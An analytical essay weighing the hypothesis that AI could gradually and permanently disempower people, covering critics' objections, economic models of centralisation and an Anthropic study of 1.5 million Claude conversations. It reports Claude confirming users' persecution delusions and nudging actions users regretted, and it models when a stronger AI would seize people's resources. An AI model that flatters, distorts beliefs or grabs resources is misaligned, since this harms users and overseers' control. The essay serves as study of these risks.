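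1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI could remove that need by doing the work instead.
3. Competition punishes companies and states that hold back.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse.
5. The result is effectively irreversible.

This is a position paper, a conference paper that argues for a view. It describes how people could lose control but does not report any measurements showing that they have.

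The claim that people will permanently lose control is much stronger than the claim that they will depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have no realistic way to get it back. A city depends completely on its waterworks, but it meets neither condition because it can replace the managers. People could also be permanently disempowered while remaining numerous and rich.

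### Why institutions serve people at all

A government that relies on income tax needs people who are healthy, educated and willing to work, while one that relies on oil needs the wells and someone to guard them. A general strike therefore badly hurts the first kind of government. Many oil states give their citizens little say, and the fear is that AI could put every government in that position. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this dependence on people from explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and argue that AI could weaken both.

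Norway doesn't fit the first premise well, because it has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least for some decades.

An opposite objection is that institutions had stopped serving most people long before AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. In a 2014 article, they concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups, the majority generally lost. Gabriele Contessa's argument that nobody controls large corporations also supports this objection. If these critics are right, most people have less control to lose than the hypothesis assumes, and weaker institutions to defend it.

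The reply is that the premise requires only that institutions serve people to some degree, and bad service is still better than none. A government that ignores most voters on trade policy may still pay for schools and sewers because it needs healthy workers who can read. Even a ruthless corporation has to keep its staff willing to work. This reply is fair, but it makes the premise hard to test, since almost any institution serves people to some degree.

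### Living without wages

The second premise holds only if AI replaces people across most of the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to happen slowly, if at all. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products. They argue that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying, supervising and auditing what AI does.

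The evidence on how quickly organizations are delegating work to AI is mixed. British banks and other financial firms have given agents little autonomy so far, while Anthropic has quickly let Claude take on more of its research. The banks are probably a better guide to the rest of the economy, because an AI laboratory is an unusually easy place to adopt AI.

Slow adoption would give governments more time, but it wouldn't by itself change the outcome. Even if a million people had jobs supervising AI, few of them might know enough to overrule it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior has less reason to stay informed as her subordinate gets better.

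*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would not lose economic power as a result. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to owners. If AI does all the work and earns nothing, the owners, who are people, get the whole $100. They could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earned significant incomes, governments could tax those incomes at more than half and give the proceeds to people.

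In this example, humanity's share of income stays at 100%, but people without property lose their wages and have no other income. This is conceded in the notes, along with a prediction that economic power will become severely concentrated.

Defenders of the hypothesis answer that property and benefits are only as secure as the state that enforces them. That is also true today, but most people can still earn a living if they lose their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. People who live on payments from the state also can't strike, so they would have to rely on their votes, and the first premise gives a reason to doubt that the state would keep responding to voters it didn't need.

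### Competition and the people at the top

Suppose one insurer has an employee read each claim, which takes three days, and another uses software that pays within a minute and charges customers less. Customers move to the second insurer, so the first drops its human review, though neither company set out to remove people from the decision. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts the same for future public institutions, which would come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and "rationally optimize it away".

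However, laws can stop companies from gaining a competitive advantage by replacing human control with software. No airline can undercut its rivals by flying passengers without a licensed pilot, so pilots keep their authority even where software could do much of the flying. A government could likewise require human review of insurance claims, although it would have to accept higher premiums and resist insurers based in more permissive countries.

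The critic's more basic doubt about this premise is that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and the people who run them, perhaps dozens in all, will want to keep their power. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what the people they work for want, the systems will warn these leaders when a policy is about to make them lose control. The leaders also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can cooperate as long as the others do. The critic guesses that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

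One good reply is that leaders who agree they should slow down still have to agree on who gives up what, and there may be no split they all consider fair. Another is that some leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. A 70-year-old head of state could prefer 20 years of enormous power to a smaller but lasting role for her country, and every leader who takes that bargain makes it harder for the others to refuse.

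### Do the losses feed on each other?

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. For example, a town's main employer might replace its staff with AI. The local newspaper might then lose its advertisers and close, leaving residents to get their news from a chatbot. If they hear little about a vote on taxing the employer, the tax could be voted down, and they would lose the revenue that would have paid for their benefits.

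Even if losses do spread like this, they need not run out of control. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss causes another half its size somewhere else. The total is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20,

and there it stops. If each loss instead caused another at least as large, people would go on losing influence until they had none left. The argument therefore needs the links between the three areas to be strong, or some outside pressure that never lets up.

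Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although threatened groups usually organise and fight back. In the town, the sacked workers might occupy the factory or elect a mayor who promises to tax it. The drivers' complaint against Uber and the class actions over Robodebt are real examples of such resistance.

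Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect AI to do. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of a powerful AI could set off a political upheaval before the AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity". This possibility makes a gradual loss of control less likely, but the upheaval could leave people with more control or less.

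Culture is the hardest of the three areas to assess. The critic argues in the notes that people with money would still decide what sells, even if AI produced most films, articles and songs. People who chose material that harmed them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The reply is that culture also shapes what people want. If AI systems write most of what a teenager reads, they partly shape what she later chooses to buy. But AI systems alone can't determine what people want as long as people own the systems and can pay for different books.

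### Whether people could take control back

The simplest objection to the last premise is that voters can withdraw authority from machines whenever they like. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The critic's notes add that a slow problem is easier to study than a sudden one, so governments could deal with it as it appears, perhaps with help from AI.

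Formal powers can become empty, however. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did when kings decided how to raise and spend it. Defenders of the hypothesis use this example to show that someone can keep a title and lose the power that came with it.

The English monarchy is a less helpful example than it looks, because its kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II was overthrown in 1688. Later monarchs, knowing what had happened to those two, gave up most of their remaining power more peacefully. If the comparison holds, people would probably notice that they were losing control and fight over it, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to a gradual one.

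*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes in a formal model when institutions would still protect people from a much stronger AI. Their protection is sufficient only while

dependence of the AI on people + cost to the AI of a conflict > share of resources people need.

Suppose people need 10% of all resources. If the AI would lose 8% without their help and another 5% in a conflict, it does better to leave them their share, because taking it would lose the AI 13%. If robots reduce the first figure to 1% and better defences reduce the second to 4%, the AI would lose only 5% and would do better to take the share. People could write laws that increase the AI's losses in a conflict, but something has to enforce those laws against the AI. According to the paper, that must be either another AI or a constraint built into the first one, so people would still need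 an AI they could trust.

The model depends on the assumption that AI is a separate party that wants what people have. None of the systems in the earlier cases fits that description. If AI remains a tool, its owners decide how it is used, and the conflict is among people.

### The owners of AI

Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI*, a review of *The Means of Prediction* by the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy, explains that the book's title adapts Karl Marx's "means of production". Kasy argues that whoever controls the means of prediction, which are data, computing infrastructure, technical expertise and energy, also chooses what AI systems try to achieve. For example, a social media company predicts which advertisements people will click because it earns money from clicks, but it could use the same data and computers to predict something else.

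Kasy's account fits most of the earlier cases well, including Meta's moderation and xAI's instructions to Grok. Democratic control over the owners would solve the problem he describes, but not the one in the hypothesis, because people who had lost control to AI itself would have no owner to regulate. His account fits the German petrol stations less well, because their owners may not have intended the high margins that their software produced, or understood how it produced them.

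The critic's notes contain a similar conclusion, reached for a different reason. The critic argues that a well-aligned AI will serve its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, so some people will always remain in control. The critic even suggests that refusing to hand decisions to such an AI could be a grave mistake, like leaving big decisions to a ten-year-old.

But an "aligned" AI could still serve different principals. If a finance ministry's AI serves the ministry as an institution, each new minister may find it easiest to approve the AI's proposals. If it serves the minister personally, she gains a power over her officials that no minister has had before. Voters lose influence in both cases, and John Danaher's worry about legitimacy applies here too, since a government can make excellent decisions without the public taking part.

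### Hayek's argument against central planning

There is an old economic argument that nobody, human or machine, could run an economy from one place. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek answered in a 1945 essay that no board could have enough information. A shopkeeper knows which customer wants peppermint ice cream, and a haulier knows which lorry is coming back half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and it would be out of date by the time anyone collected it. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge must make the decisions, which prices then coordinate.

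In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how far AI weakens this argument. Their model has a head office and two local managers, each running, say, a café. Whoever owns a café decides how to use it. A manager who owns her café also has more reason to work hard, because she could break away and run it alone, and so can expect a bigger share of the results.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth *v* when she cooperates with head office using only her own café. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for that hour is

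- *λv*/6 if head office owns both cafés, and
- *v*/6 + *αv*/2 if she owns hers.

Here *λ*, which is at least 1, measures how much more her effort is worth when head office runs the cafés together. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, is the part of *v* that she could earn without head office. Multiplying both rewards by 6/*v* shows that central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

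Central ownership also leaves head office's incentives at least as strong, so the whole business is then better off with it. If a manager could earn a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to make her effort more than 60% more valuable.

All of this assumes that head office can get the manager's knowledge. If it can't, Hayek is entirely right in the model. Head office gains nothing from owning a café that it can't run without her, while she loses a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. AI changes this first by turning local knowledge into data. With sales records and a good AI model, someone a thousand miles away might now be able to see the demand for peppermint ice cream.

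AI's other effect is on how much head office can deal with at once. With *N* cafés, of which head office can process only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

For 21 cafés and the same *α* of 0.2, the bracket is 1.22. If head office can follow only 7 cafés, the condition requires *λ* to exceed 3.66, meaning that coordination makes each manager's effort more than 3.66 times as valuable. If software lets head office follow all 21, a gain of just over 22% is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can sometimes be better even when they aren't met.

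Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, a program at the head office of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to promote and when to call in more staff. The chain's co-founder said a manager's job was to "execute the plan – not to plan". Between 1977 and 2007, businesses with a single shop fell from about half of American retail to a third. Neither example involved modern AI, but the Mrs. Fields program is good evidence that software can centralise decisions. The decline of single-shop businesses is much weaker evidence, because big chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk.

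Some knowledge will probably stay local. AI systems do worse on rare cases because they have little data on them, and people may insist on a human judge or doctor. The law can also keep decisions from being centralised by blocking mergers or data pooling. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy if AI keeps improving. They also warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation.

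This mostly supports Kasy's view, since control moves from many managers to one head office that people own. But it also removes a protection for workers that Hayek's argument implied. An employer who needs what only the café manager knows has to leave her some authority and pay her reasonably well. And if head office can keep track of 21 cafés only through its software, its directors may have little real authority over the plan they send out.

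### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to measure anything called disempowerment, concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote the Kulveit paper.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first, although she doesn't really think they matter most. Or it might write a public comment for her that misstates her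 view.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations with the potential to cause one of these distortions. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. The main results were:

- Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' delusions that somebody was persecuting them.
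- Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each kind still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.
- Signs that a distortion had really happened appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users sent a message that Claude had written and then regretted it. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements.
- About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

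The rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures for actual distortions are probably too low, because few people come back to tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice.

The ratings could be wrong in either direction. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. On a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small errors also matter a lot in counts of rare events. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

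In a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but a change in who gives feedback could explain it. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. That is a problem for any company that trains its models on user approval, though some people may like being told what to do.

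The study doesn't show that institutions are losing control, and it distinguishes what it measured from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests one link between the two. Before autonomous AI takes over a job, teams of people and AI will compete for it. If those teams win because they are fast, but the people in them pass on judgements they don't really share, more and more of the economy's work will reflect values that nobody holds.

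*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes scoring each country on human influence over its culture. The score would be a weighted average of four parts: the share of popular works created mainly by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.6, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 on these parts would get 0.55 overall.

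The average would hide the 0.1, which could well be the most important figure. The second part would also count every automated feed as a loss of human influence, even one that did exactly what an editor wanted. Like the surveys of companies that use AI, it would measure how much software does, but not who decides what the software is for.

### Evidence that would test each premise

Better evidence would have to come from what institutions do once they need people less. The table lists some observations that would support or weaken each premise.

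| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments that come to rely less on taxes from work cut services or ignore elections | Such governments treat citizens as well as before |
| AI removes the need | Wages and taxes on work keep shrinking as a share of the economy where AI spreads fastest | Adoption stalls, or new jobs keep wages' share steady |
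| Competition punishes those who hold back | Firms that keep human review lose customers, and governments relax their rules to help them | Firms keep human review and their customers, or the law binds all their rivals too |
| Losses reinforce one another | Regions that lose jobs to AI later lose political influence and local media | Job losses lead to protests and to laws that restore people's influence |
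| The result is irreversible | An organisation that badly wants to withdraw a system, and has the right to, finds that it can't | Organisations withdraw important systems and carry on |

Several of these need careful comparison. Wages can fall as a share of the economy because of trade or weaker unions, for instance, so researchers would need to check whether they fell most where firms had adopted the most AI. The first premise may be impossible to test properly for decades, since no government is yet funded mainly by the work of machines.

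The last premise is easier to test on a small scale, because nobody has to wait for a crisis. A tax office could switch off its audit models for a week each year and have inspectors choose the cases. The office would learn roughly what it takes to work without the models or, if the inspectors couldn't manage, would discover the problem while the people who built the models were still there to help.
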